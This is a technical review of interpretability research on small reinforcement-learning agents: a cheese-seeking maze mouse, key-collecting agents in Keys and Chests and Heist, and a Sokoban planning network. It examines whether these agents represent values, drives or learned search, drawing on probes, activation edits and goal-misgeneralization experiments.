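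That commenter also suggested repeating the subtraction at different layers. In layers that still mostly decode the image, subtraction should act like removing the cheese. The layer where it stops having this effect would be where the network has started to plan its moves. The original experiments concentrated on one layer about halfway through the network.

The reader who raised the objection expected an agent's values to be the parts that give reliable control over its behavior, with a utility function as the classic example. The reader also expected that editing beliefs would become less reliable as agents made more complicated plans. Turner agreed that this kind of retargeting was probably impractical for very advanced AI, and said he was more interested in how the motivational circuits are structured.

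Probes trained in 2024 give further reason to separate information about cheese from attraction to it. In a maze without walls, the probes could detect whether cheese was present from almost every layer of the network, wherever the mouse was, but the cheese changed the mouse's moves mainly when the mouse was close to it. The team did not test whether any of the 11 channels weakens as the mouse loses interest, as a value signal should.

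### Channels for directions

The edits halfway through the network don't show how the attractions to the cheese and the corner combine. In July 2023 another researcher looked for the answer in the last convolutional layer, just before the network turns its grids into action probabilities. The researcher compared the activations for two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other.

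Channel 121 was strongly active when the mouse needed to go up to reach the cheese, and channel 73 when it needed to go right. When the cheese was in its old 5 × 5 region, a high total in one of these channels almost always gave the correct direction. The same channels often indicated the direction of the top-right corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

At decision squares, when the activations of channel 73 added up to more than 30, the mouse went right in 98 per cent of mazes, whether the cheese was in the old region or outside it. The cheese was to the right in all of those cases when it was in the old region, but in only about a third of them when it was outside. In the rest, the corner was to the right. The later layers responded to the channel in the same way even when it led the mouse away from the cheese.

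The researcher tested the causal role of channel 121 by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40 to 52 per cent, a substantial gain from removing one channel of a network trained to find cheese. The same edit would presumably hurt performance in mazes where the mouse needs to go up.

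These channels represent directions, and both attractions act through them. The researcher proposed that many components of the network each push toward an action, that the last layers add up these pushes, and that the mouse goes wherever the total is larger. If so, the attractions to the cheese and the corner are compared on a common scale, but it is a scale for actions, which nearly every policy network has in its final layer. An earlier layer may still choose between the cheese and the corner and pass on only the direction of the one it chose. The experiment can't rule this out because it starts at a point where the network may already have chosen.

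### What people predicted

After the first round of experiments, but before publishing the results, Turner asked readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), posted under the username TurnTrout. One question was how likely it was that the network had a single mesa-objective that it planned over, several goals that become active in different contexts, or something weirder than both.

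Four readers put the probability of a single objective at 0.5, 10, 10 and 80 per cent. For several contextual goals, three gave 60, 20 and 15 per cent, while the fourth said it depended on the definition and put 99 per cent on "something weirder". The team decided in favour of several contextual goals. However, the mouse stopping short of the corner could equally be evidence for "something weirder", and the post gives no rule for distinguishing the two.

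Another question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75 per cent of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01 per cent of the activations. Readers who answered put the probability between 1 and 40 per cent. The edit to channel 55 changed a single activation, or 0.003 per cent of the total, so it was within the limit. It is unclear whether it worked in 75 per cent of mazes, because the paper reports path probabilities and not a success rate. One reader was 75 per cent confident that the team would be unable to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. Turner's rough estimates suggest that the reader was wrong about the top left but correct about the bottom right.

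Turner promised to publish the team's own answers later, so the post does not show how well shard theory predicted the results. The clearest prediction the team reported making from the theory was about visual closeness, the effect with the weakest statistical support.

Turner also argued that the results refute a very confident form of the view that reinforcement learning selects goals that maximize training reward. The mouse is drawn to the top-right region, even though going there would not have maximized training reward. Another commenter doubted that anyone held such a view, because it would predict that the network memorized its training mazes.

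### Why a single value could also explain the choices

In the regression, features of the maze predict which place the mouse goes to, and Mini and colleagues take this as evidence for several goals. But an agent with one fixed value function would also make different choices in different mazes. Suppose a mouse values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 5, and discounts both by 5 per cent per step. At a fork with the cheese 5 steps away and the corner 10 steps away, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.95⁵, or 7.74, and the corner is worth 5 × 0.95¹⁰, or 2.99, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 25 steps away instead, it is worth only 2.77, so the mouse goes to the corner. The mouse would appear to have two goals that depend on the situation, although it always compares the discounted values of the cheese and the corner on one scale.

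This simple mouse doesn't reproduce all the data, because it has no reason to prefer cheese near the corner when the number of steps is the same, or to care about straight-line distance. The team considered a more elaborate single value that might explain the corner effect. The mouse could get some value at every step from being near the top right, plus a bonus for reaching the cheese, while ignoring that the cheese ends the episode. Cheese near the corner would then be more attractive because fetching it would keep the mouse in a good area. The team doubted that this value would fit the data in detail but did not rule it out. They also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be harder to reconcile with a single stable value.

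The regression also uses a single scale. It multiplies each of the three distances by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability of getting the cheese. This doesn't show that the network works that way, because with only two options any choice probability fits a single scale, and the log-odds test needs at least three options.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested new maze agents with many more options. They used PPO to train 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 of the agents on one goal object throughout and the other 96 on one goal and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

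For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score and used the softmax to turn differences between scores into choice probabilities. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the object pairs and tested them on the rest. In 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required this consistency, because each agent had only one goal object at a time and never had to rank the others.

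The agents trained in two stages also kept some attraction to features of their first goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. The mouse's attraction to the corner could likewise be left over from early in training, if it first learned to go to the top right and only later learned to look for cheese. In Brown and Young's agents, a single score for each object still described the choices well when an old attraction remained, so a leftover attraction isn't necessarily a separate drive.

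The 89.73 per cent figure measures only whether the scores predict the more popular object, not whether the log-odds add up, so an agent with a strict order of priority could also do very well on it. Brown and Young studied only the agents' behaviour, so they can't say whether the networks contain anything that corresponds to the scores. Mini and colleagues looked inside their network, but the mouse could choose only between the cheese and the corner.

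## Agents that collect several objects: keys, chests and gems

Games with keys, chests and gems offer an agent more choices than the mouse had, but keys complicate the question because they are useful only for what they open. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. An agent that collects keys may have a drive for keys, or it may be estimating, accurately or not, how much they will help it earn reward later.

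### Surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues built a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent adds keys to its inventory by walking over them. If it has a key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for the keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

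In the test mazes the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys had nothing to open. Collecting the extra keys earns no reward and delays opening the chest. With the team's discount factor of 0.999, reaching a chest 200 steps later cuts its discounted reward by about 18 per cent. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed.

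Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn than the intended one because, in training, the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, and the two are correlated. An agent that is still moving at random will often come across keys, but it can open a chest only if it has already found a key.

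### A second drive or a bad estimate

Counting keys and chests shows why the training mazes could not teach the agent when to stop collecting keys. In a maze with K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests, so one more key adds a chest only if K is less than C. The rule "a key is worth a chest" is exactly right in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it is wrong about seven of the ten keys, because the agent runs out of chests after using three.

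With PPO, the agent would learn this rule through the critic. Early in training, when the agent picks up keys by chance, the critic learns that returns are higher when the agent holds a key, so the policy becomes more likely to go to keys. An accurate critic would stop reinforcing key collection once the agent had enough keys for the remaining chests. But when chests outnumber keys, the agent rarely has enough, so the critic gets almost no data to learn this from.

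The agent could therefore collect surplus keys because it has a single value with one bad estimate in it, or because a separate mechanism makes it approach keys whatever the chests are worth. It may also treat keys as a final goal and still weigh them against chests on one scale, so showing that keys are no longer just a means would not show that the agent has two drives.

Researchers could investigate this by keeping the number of keys fixed and removing chests a few at a time. If the agent became less attracted to keys, it would have at least a rough estimate of their usefulness. If its attraction did not change even with no chests left, researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether the agent had a very bad estimate or valued keys as a final goal, and they would have to look for a link between keys and chests inside the network.

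The agent may chase the keys in its inventory because the network mistakes the icons for keys in the maze. Its inventory would rarely have been full during training, when keys were scarce and there was always another chest to open. An agent with a single value would also chase the icons if it misread them, so the chase is weak evidence for a separate drive, even though no sensible plan includes walking to an icon.

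### How the training levels change the result

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game on a simple grid and varied the share of training levels that exposed the mistake. The usual levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while those that exposed the mistake had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under ordinary training, which samples levels at random from a fixed mixture, the agent still collected too many keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels exposed the mistake. In another of their games, where a mouse must go to a piece of cheese and not to a dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

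They also prove that ordinary training can leave such a mistake in place. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are revealing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at this one, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

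Their remedy, minimax-regret training, seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. In practice, a second program stores levels on which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret on the revealing levels, so it should train on them more often. If training gets within ε of the minimax optimum, the policy is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels.

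This worked very well when the researchers calculated the best possible return with a graph algorithm. Their most flexible method, which also edits levels to make new ones, avoided the mistake even when only one level in 100,000 could reveal it. Without that calculation, the program has to estimate the best possible return from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. Suppose three chests are available but the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one on average, its estimated regret is zero, but its true regret is two chests. With this estimate, the same method did worse on Keys and Chests than ordinary training.

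The reward rule was the same throughout, so how strongly the agent pursues surplus keys depends on which levels it trained on. A bad value estimate would explain this, since more relevant experience would correct it. A separate drive would explain it about as well, since training could weaken the drive or teach the network to switch it off when there are enough keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured returns and did not look inside the networks.

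### Four objects in a fixed order

A master's student at the University of Cape Town did examine the internals of an agent that collects several objects. The agent plays Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted to make Keys and Chests. *EnvGen* (2024), a paper on generating training levels with language models, describes the rules. A gem lies in a maze behind up to three coloured locks, which the agent must open in order. When all three locks are present, it needs the blue key, then the green, then the red. The game rewards the agent only for stealing the gem, so the keys are useful only for reaching it.

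Mini and colleagues had found channels that track the cheese's position, and the student wanted to extend their work to an agent with several targets. The student used a smaller version of their network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, and trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The trained agent mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

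The student then put the agent in a maze shaped like a cross, with no locks and one object in each arm. Only the gem was worth anything, and the agent could have gone straight to it, but it took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. This resembles its behaviour with the surplus keys. Blue keys had always been worth fetching in training, and the agent kept fetching them when they opened nothing.

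To find out how the network represents the four objects, the student placed the agent at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and recorded one walk to the object at the end of an arm. At every step, the student also gave the network three copies of the screen that differed only in the object at the end of the arm. The student then averaged each channel's activations over the whole grid and tracked how that average changed during the walk.

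The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. Each channel's four curves rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. The student concluded that the network reuses the same channels for every object and encodes which object is the target by how active those channels are.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The four screens show the same maze with the agent in the same place and differ only in a small patch, so most of what changes a channel's average during the walk is identical in all four. A filter that responded slightly more to yellow than to blue would also produce parallel curves at different heights, even if it didn't encode a target.

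### Adding one number to a whole layer

If activation levels determine the agent's target, shifting them should change the target. The student tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same constant to every activation in a layer, and tried a range of constants.

| Layer | Constant added | Object and how often the agent took it |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
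| conv4a | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem, 12% |

The agent could still navigate, although at the extremes it more often collected nothing. The gem was hardest to select in the later layers. The best result was 50 per cent in the first layer, compared with 3 per cent in conv4a. The student's other edits, including steering vectors like those of Mini and colleagues, gave much less precise control.

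The almost complete switch from blue to green is hard to explain if the activation levels are simply scores of each object's worth and the agent goes to whichever object scores highest. Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the edit should not affect the choice. The later layers are not linear, so the constant may not cancel exactly, but this would not easily explain such a large change.

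The student proposes that activation levels rise as the game goes on, so adding a constant makes an early position look like a later one, in which the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This accounts for the green key but not for the rest of the table. A larger constant should select the red key and then the gem, but in conv4a, subtracting a constant selects the red key. The student suggests that the signal may somehow wrap around, and says it is hard to predict which constant will select which object.

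### Marking the places still to visit

In some channels, activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it jump to nearly zero, so the channel's average rises over the game. The student calls this spatial gating. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average over the grid rose from −12.6 at the start of one game to −0.8 at the end.

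To test whether these regions guide the agent, the student zeroed the activations in three arms of the cross. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm in every test. When the student shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained, so the edit acts on places rather than particular objects. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to get this result every time.

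The student writes that the negative activations suppress objectives whose turn has not come, but also that they mark places as worth visiting. The experiment supports the second description. If the negative values were keeping the agent out of those arms, setting them to zero should have drawn it towards them, but it stayed away.

Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so setting them to zero gives better causal evidence than setting them to the constants. But zeroing a region may remove all the information that later layers receive about it, including that it contains a key. The agent would then choose the only object it could still detect. Readers raised the same objection about the cheese vector. The 13 channels might be a gate that opens and closes regions, or they might carry most of the information about what each region contains.

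### Reading the current target

The student also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object the agent should collect next and which direction it should move in.

| Probe predicts | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

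The fc layers come after the convolutional ones and combine information from the whole grid. The student interprets these figures as showing that the network first identifies the target and then works out a route. The scores for the next object decline after conv3a, which fits that interpretation. The scores for direction fit it less well, because direction is almost as easy to read in conv3a as in fc2.

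The low scores at both ends of the network are probably a limitation of the probes. The probe on the whole of conv1a performed no better than chance, yet individual channels in that layer detect particular objects with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Five respond to blue keys, five to red keys and three to the gem. The network therefore begins with separate detectors and merges them later. The low score for direction in fc3 is also odd, because the agent moves very well and something close to the output must determine where it goes.

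The probe could score 99.3 per cent on the next object without reading the agent's goal, because in an ordinary level the next object follows from which keys are left. If the blue key is still on the screen, for example, it is next, so the probe could be reading only the stage of the game. A more informative test would apply the probe in the cross-shaped maze, after an edit that sends the agent to the green key while the blue one is still there, and check whether the probe's prediction changes with the agent's choice.

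The student tested whether the objects only seemed to share channels because each channel mixed several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, so the student trained five on each of the layers conv3a and conv4a. The autoencoders reproduced the original activations almost perfectly, but none of them assigned the objects to separate directions. Setting a single direction to different values at one spot in the maze could attract the agent to different objects, and so could setting a single original channel. Most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These results give some information about the weights, but the network would almost never use such values in play.

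### Worth or stage of the game

We might expect shared channels with graded levels from an agent that puts all its options on one scale, but also from one that tracks its progress through the sequence. The two kinds of agent are nearly impossible to tell apart in normal play, because the most valuable item to pursue is always the next one in the sequence.

The cross-shaped maze does separate them, and there the agent's choices follow the sequence. A signal for the objects' true worth would have ranked the gem first. But the agent may have an inaccurate estimate of worth that rates blue keys highly wherever they appear. To test for that, the student would have needed to raise the level for one object alone and check whether it gained equally, in log-odds, against each of the others, but the constants changed the whole layer at once. Varying the distances would also help. If the agent chose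 a green key 3 squares away over a blue key 15 squares away, it would be weighing distance against the type of key. Under a strict order of priority, it would go to the blue key regardless of distance.

The student notes that the results come from one game and one small network, and that a full-sized network might solve the same game differently. Most of the results also come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The spatial gating appears in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drift. Adding a constant reliably redirects the agent, but the student can't be sure that it acts on the mechanism that normally selects the target.

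The game's design limits the conclusion more than any of this. The keys are all steps towards one reward, and the locks fix their order, so during training the agent never has to give up one object to get another. To pick its next target, it needs only a list: the blue key if there is one, otherwise the green, otherwise the red, otherwise the gem. Such a list doesn't assign values to the objects, and calling its four entries drives would be an exaggeration. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes something similar in a small agent in an open-ended environment. A search for goal-directed reasoning found only reflexes tied to particular goals, and edits could partly redirect these reflexes.

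An agent has to weigh its goals against each other only if they compete, for instance when two objects each earn a reward and the agent has time to reach only one. Keys and Chests comes closer to this than Heist, because every step towards a surplus key delays reaching a chest. For Keys and Chests, though, Langosco and colleagues examined only the agent's behaviour.

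## Reverse-engineering the planner in a Sokoban network

An agent in Heist can follow a fixed list of objects, but a Sokoban agent has to work out new routes for the boxes on every level. Researchers have traced how one Sokoban network does this in more detail than anyone has for the maze or key-collecting agents. They found activations that determine which of several routes a box will take, and compared them to a value function. The comparison holds only in part, because the activations rank the routes open to a single box but don't measure how much reward each route would earn.

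### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a 10 × 10 board with walls around the edge, four boxes and four target squares. The agent pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the agent can no longer finish the level. The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 on every step. An agent that finishes in 30 steps, the median for the training levels, earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 before discounting. Solving the level matters far more than solving it quickly, but the shorter of two successful routes earns more.

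Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), where they tested whether an ordinary network could learn to plan without a model of the game or a search program. They built the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, from convolutional layers with a memory that carries activations from one step to the next. The DRC(3,3) version has three of these layers and runs them three times, or ticks, before each move, which makes nine layers of computation per move. The last layer's output goes back into the first layer at the next tick. The team trained the network with IMPALA, using an actor and a critic on one shared body. The penalty per step was 0.01, a tenth of the penalty in the later studies.

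After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84 per cent for the best network with a built-in planning procedure. It also coped well with up to seven boxes, although it had trained with four. When the researchers gave it more time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. Guez and colleagues took these results as signs of planning, which they deliberately defined by an agent's behaviour and not by its mechanism.

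It was still unclear what the network does with the extra time. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 forum post from the research organisation FAR.AI, announced a publicly downloadable copy of the network and presented it as a mesa-optimizer. A reader asked for evidence that it was searching at all. The extra ticks might only let the network process the current position more elaborately, as additional layers would.

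### Plans that a probe can read

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for plans inside it. They used two kinds of linear probe. For each square of the board, one predicts whether the agent will push a box off that square later in the game and, if so, in which direction. The other predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. Each probe receives only the 32 activations that one layer stores for that square. In the second layer, the box probe had F1 scores of 91 to 93 for the four directions. A probe given only the square's contents scored 0 for three directions and 31 for the fourth, so the predictions depend on something the network has computed.

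The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as up, left, left. Probes for the agent's move one to ten steps later did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan less as a list of moves than as a direction for each square.

Bush and colleagues displayed the probes' predictions tick by tick to watch the arrows develop. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In some levels, the arrows first trace a short route with an obstacle in it, then change to a longer one. The researchers interpret this as evaluation, in which the network forms a plan, detects a problem and revises the plan. But the probes show only that the arrows changed, not whether the network scored the two routes.

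To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, the researchers made 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

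| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The arrows clearly influence what the agent does. But the edits overwrite the plan, so they don't explain why the network normally prefers the short route.

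In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained the FAR.AI copy of the network, found that it plans far ahead. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Using the probe to edit the plan failed about half the time, partly because the network seemed to override changes that would trap a box. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

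The plans also help to explain why extra time improves performance, because they become longer and more accurate over the first few steps. On levels that the network could solve only with six extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. The agent often gains time by walking in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving, and the agent did this in place of many of the circles. The step penalty therefore affects what the network learns to do, but that doesn't mean the network represents the penalty as a number.

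### The failed search for each plan's value

In the same study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number that measures how good each plan is. They define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. To find such values, they trained probes to predict the critic's output.

| What the probe received | Share of the variation in the critic's output that it explained |
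|---|---|
| Activations from the whole board | 97.7–99.7%, depending on the layer |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
| Activations from one square | 41.0–79.2% |

The researchers checked whether the single-square probe gave different readings along different routes, as it might have if the network stored a separate value for each plan. They found no such pattern. They also found little relation between the extra time the network needed on a level and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not choose by evaluating several plans. A year later, members of the team described a competition between routes, based on a close study of the network's weights.

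### The channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, inspected all 96 of the network's channels, 32 in each of its three layers, instead of using probes. Twenty of the channels each track one direction of box movement. If a box-right channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square at some point. Ten more do the same for the agent's own movement, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark the targets, eight pass on the agent's next move and 21 have no clear meaning.

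Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, which a single arrow can't represent. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Once the first box has crossed the square, the arrow for the second box moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

The agent-movement channels plan the agent's own route. They copy the arrows for the boxes and shift them one square back, to where the agent has to stand to push. They also build a path from the agent to the box. Four more channels pick out the arrow on the agent's current square, another four spread that arrow across the whole board, and the final layers turn it into a move.

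The team tested these labels at 10,000 moments in play by editing the channels to make the agent take a different action.

| Channels edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The high scores for the next-move channels are unsurprising because these channels are so close to the output. The box-movement score is more informative because those channels act several stages earlier, and it is slightly better than the 2024 probe's 82.5 per cent. Agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the team included the moments when it was, which lowered these channels' score.

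Another experiment tested whether the path channels store the plan from one step to the next. For a given group of channels, the researchers replaced the stored activations with those that the network computes from the previous screen alone, starting with an empty memory. This removes what the channels have built up over earlier steps but keeps what they can compute in one step. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore hold most of the stored plan, but the others contribute something. The team suspects that some of the unlabelled channels help with harder levels.

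### How paths grow and die

The weights that connect the path channels show how the network builds paths. It starts with short fragments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. In a box-right channel, for instance, filters on the input image activate a few squares to the right of a box, where the box could go, and a few to the left of a target, from which a box could reach it.

Other filters, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments. In the box-right channel, a forward kernel spreads activation from one square to the square on its right, and a backward kernel spreads it to the square on its left, so a path can also grow from the target towards the box. Turn kernels pass activation between directions, for example from box-right to box-down. They have smaller weights than the forward and backward kernels, so a path usually continues straight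 until something blocks it. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the path from growing through them. The researchers compare these kernels to the transition model in an ordinary planning program, which specifies the position that follows each move.

The kernels also remove dead ends, because they spread negative activation just as they spread positive activation. The team traced this on a 20 × 20 level where a path grows backward from the target and reaches a fork. The path goes straight on, meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall, where the activation becomes strongly negative. The kernels spread this negative activation back along the path, weakening the arrows until the other branch at the fork takes over. That branch joins the path growing from the box, completing the plan.

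When the researchers made the activation near the second wall positive, the dead end remained and the network planned a route through the wall. They then repeated the edit on 512 levels, at moments when an arrow next to a negative square had lost more than half its strength in one step. Making the negative square positive preserved the arrow in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The lower figure is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a short-term arrow can also disappear when a different direction wins at the same square.

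### Two equally good paths

Pruning doesn't help when two paths both work. In one of the team's test levels, a box can reach the target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down. By the second tick, arrows for both routes have appeared, and the down and right channels are about equally active at the box's square. Both routes keep growing for several ticks. By the end of the second step, the down channel dominates at the box's square, and the right-first route fades.

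The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at every square. Suppose down starts at 1.0 and right at 0.8, and on each tick both lose half of the other's activation. After one tick, down is at 0.6 and right is at 0.3. After two, down is at 0.45 and right is at 0. The direction that started slightly stronger has eliminated the other, so the researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In the real network, each channel also reinforces itself, and another function limits the size of the result. When the researchers set the weights between the down and right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

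The network picks the down route on this level because the down channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the right channels do. Both routes earn the same reward, so it doesn't matter how the network breaks the tie. But the down channels' higher activation doesn't mean that the network expects more reward from going down.

The long-term channels aren't part of the competition, so a plan for later can remain at a square where another direction has just won. The inhibition developed within the first 19 million of about 2 billion training steps. The team also found path channels and extension kernels in four networks trained from other random starting weights. Most of these had the same pattern of inhibition, so it was not specific to one training run.

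### What the activations measure

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function because these activations combine positive and negative signals along a path and determine which path survives. Each activation corresponds to a square and a direction, so the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the Q-value of an action.

Return depends on the length of the route. Suppose only one box is left, so finishing the level earns 11, and one route to the target takes 7 pushes while another takes 13. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, and if the agent takes no other steps, the short route has a return of about 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. An accurate Q function would clearly favour the short route.

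The researchers built a level with a long route and a short route to the target. They wrote both into the network's memory, stopping each two squares from the target. Both routes then reached the target, but the long one arrived with more activation, so the network kept it and deleted the short one. When the researchers stopped the long route three squares from the target and the short one two squares from it, the network kept the short one.

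In normal play, the network usually picks the shorter route because paths grow by one square per layer. If two paths start growing together, the shorter one connects first and its activation then suppresses the other, so the network doesn't need to measure length. When the researchers gave the longer path a head start, the preference for shorter routes disappeared.

The researchers conclude that the activations don't capture the length of a plan at all, which may be slightly too strong. On boards larger than the training levels, activation fades as a path grows and can die out after 10 to 15 squares. The network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15, but after the researchers multiplied the weights that update its memory by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 × 25. Fading would put long routes at a small disadvantage, much as a discount factor does. The two-route experiment can't rule this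 out because the researchers drew most of each path themselves.

Unlike the path channels, the critic has to account for the step cost, because it learns to predict returns. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, since more active squares mean more steps to go and a lower return. The main support for this conjecture is the 2024 value probe, which did almost as well with each channel's average over the board as with all the activations. On a board of fixed size, an average contains the same information as a total. But the probe could succeed even if the critic doesn't use that total, and the team doesn't report testing whether adding arrows lowers the critic's estimate.

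If the conjecture is right, the network evaluates its situation in two ways. The critic includes the step cost but has no effect on the agent's moves after training. The path activations, which determine those moves, leave out the step cost.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, citing its planning process and learned value function as evidence. They have been more cautious about the value function elsewhere. In their slides for a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but write that they can identify only "sort of a value function". The 2025 paper had "value function" in its full title. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the ICLR version,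 drops the phrase from both the title and the abstract, and its abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm".

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search and an explicit objective. The evidence for a search is good. The network extends several paths at once, drops those that hit walls and keeps one. When the researchers disable one of these steps, the network makes the expected mistake. This largely answers the question of whether the network only processes the position more elaborately. It reruns the same filters on each tick, as a deeper network might, but those filters extend and prune candidate paths.

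It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. Some channels mark where the targets are, but the researchers have not found a component that scores a finished plan against a goal. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the filters that start and stop the paths.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier post from FAR.AI, describes a simpler network that eliminates dead ends until only the path between two points remains. The post describes the network as technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points, but not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers because it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network solves much harder problems, but its known mechanism also does little more than connect boxes to targets.

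### A common scale for one box

The path activations pass several of the tests for an internal value. They cover all four directions, they fall when a route hits a wall, and editing them changes the agent's moves. At a single square, the outcome depends on which direction has the largest activation, so the network compares the routes for one box on a common scale.

However, the edits can't separate the value of a route from the plan to take it. The activation of a box-down channel represents both the plan to push the box down and the strength of that option against the others, so raising it changes both. Researchers could test for a value by measuring how much extra activation a route needs to beat one that is five squares shorter. If the amount were stable across levels, activation would offset length at a consistent rate, as it should in a value function. If the first path to connect won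 regardless of the other's activation, the choice would depend more on timing than on value.

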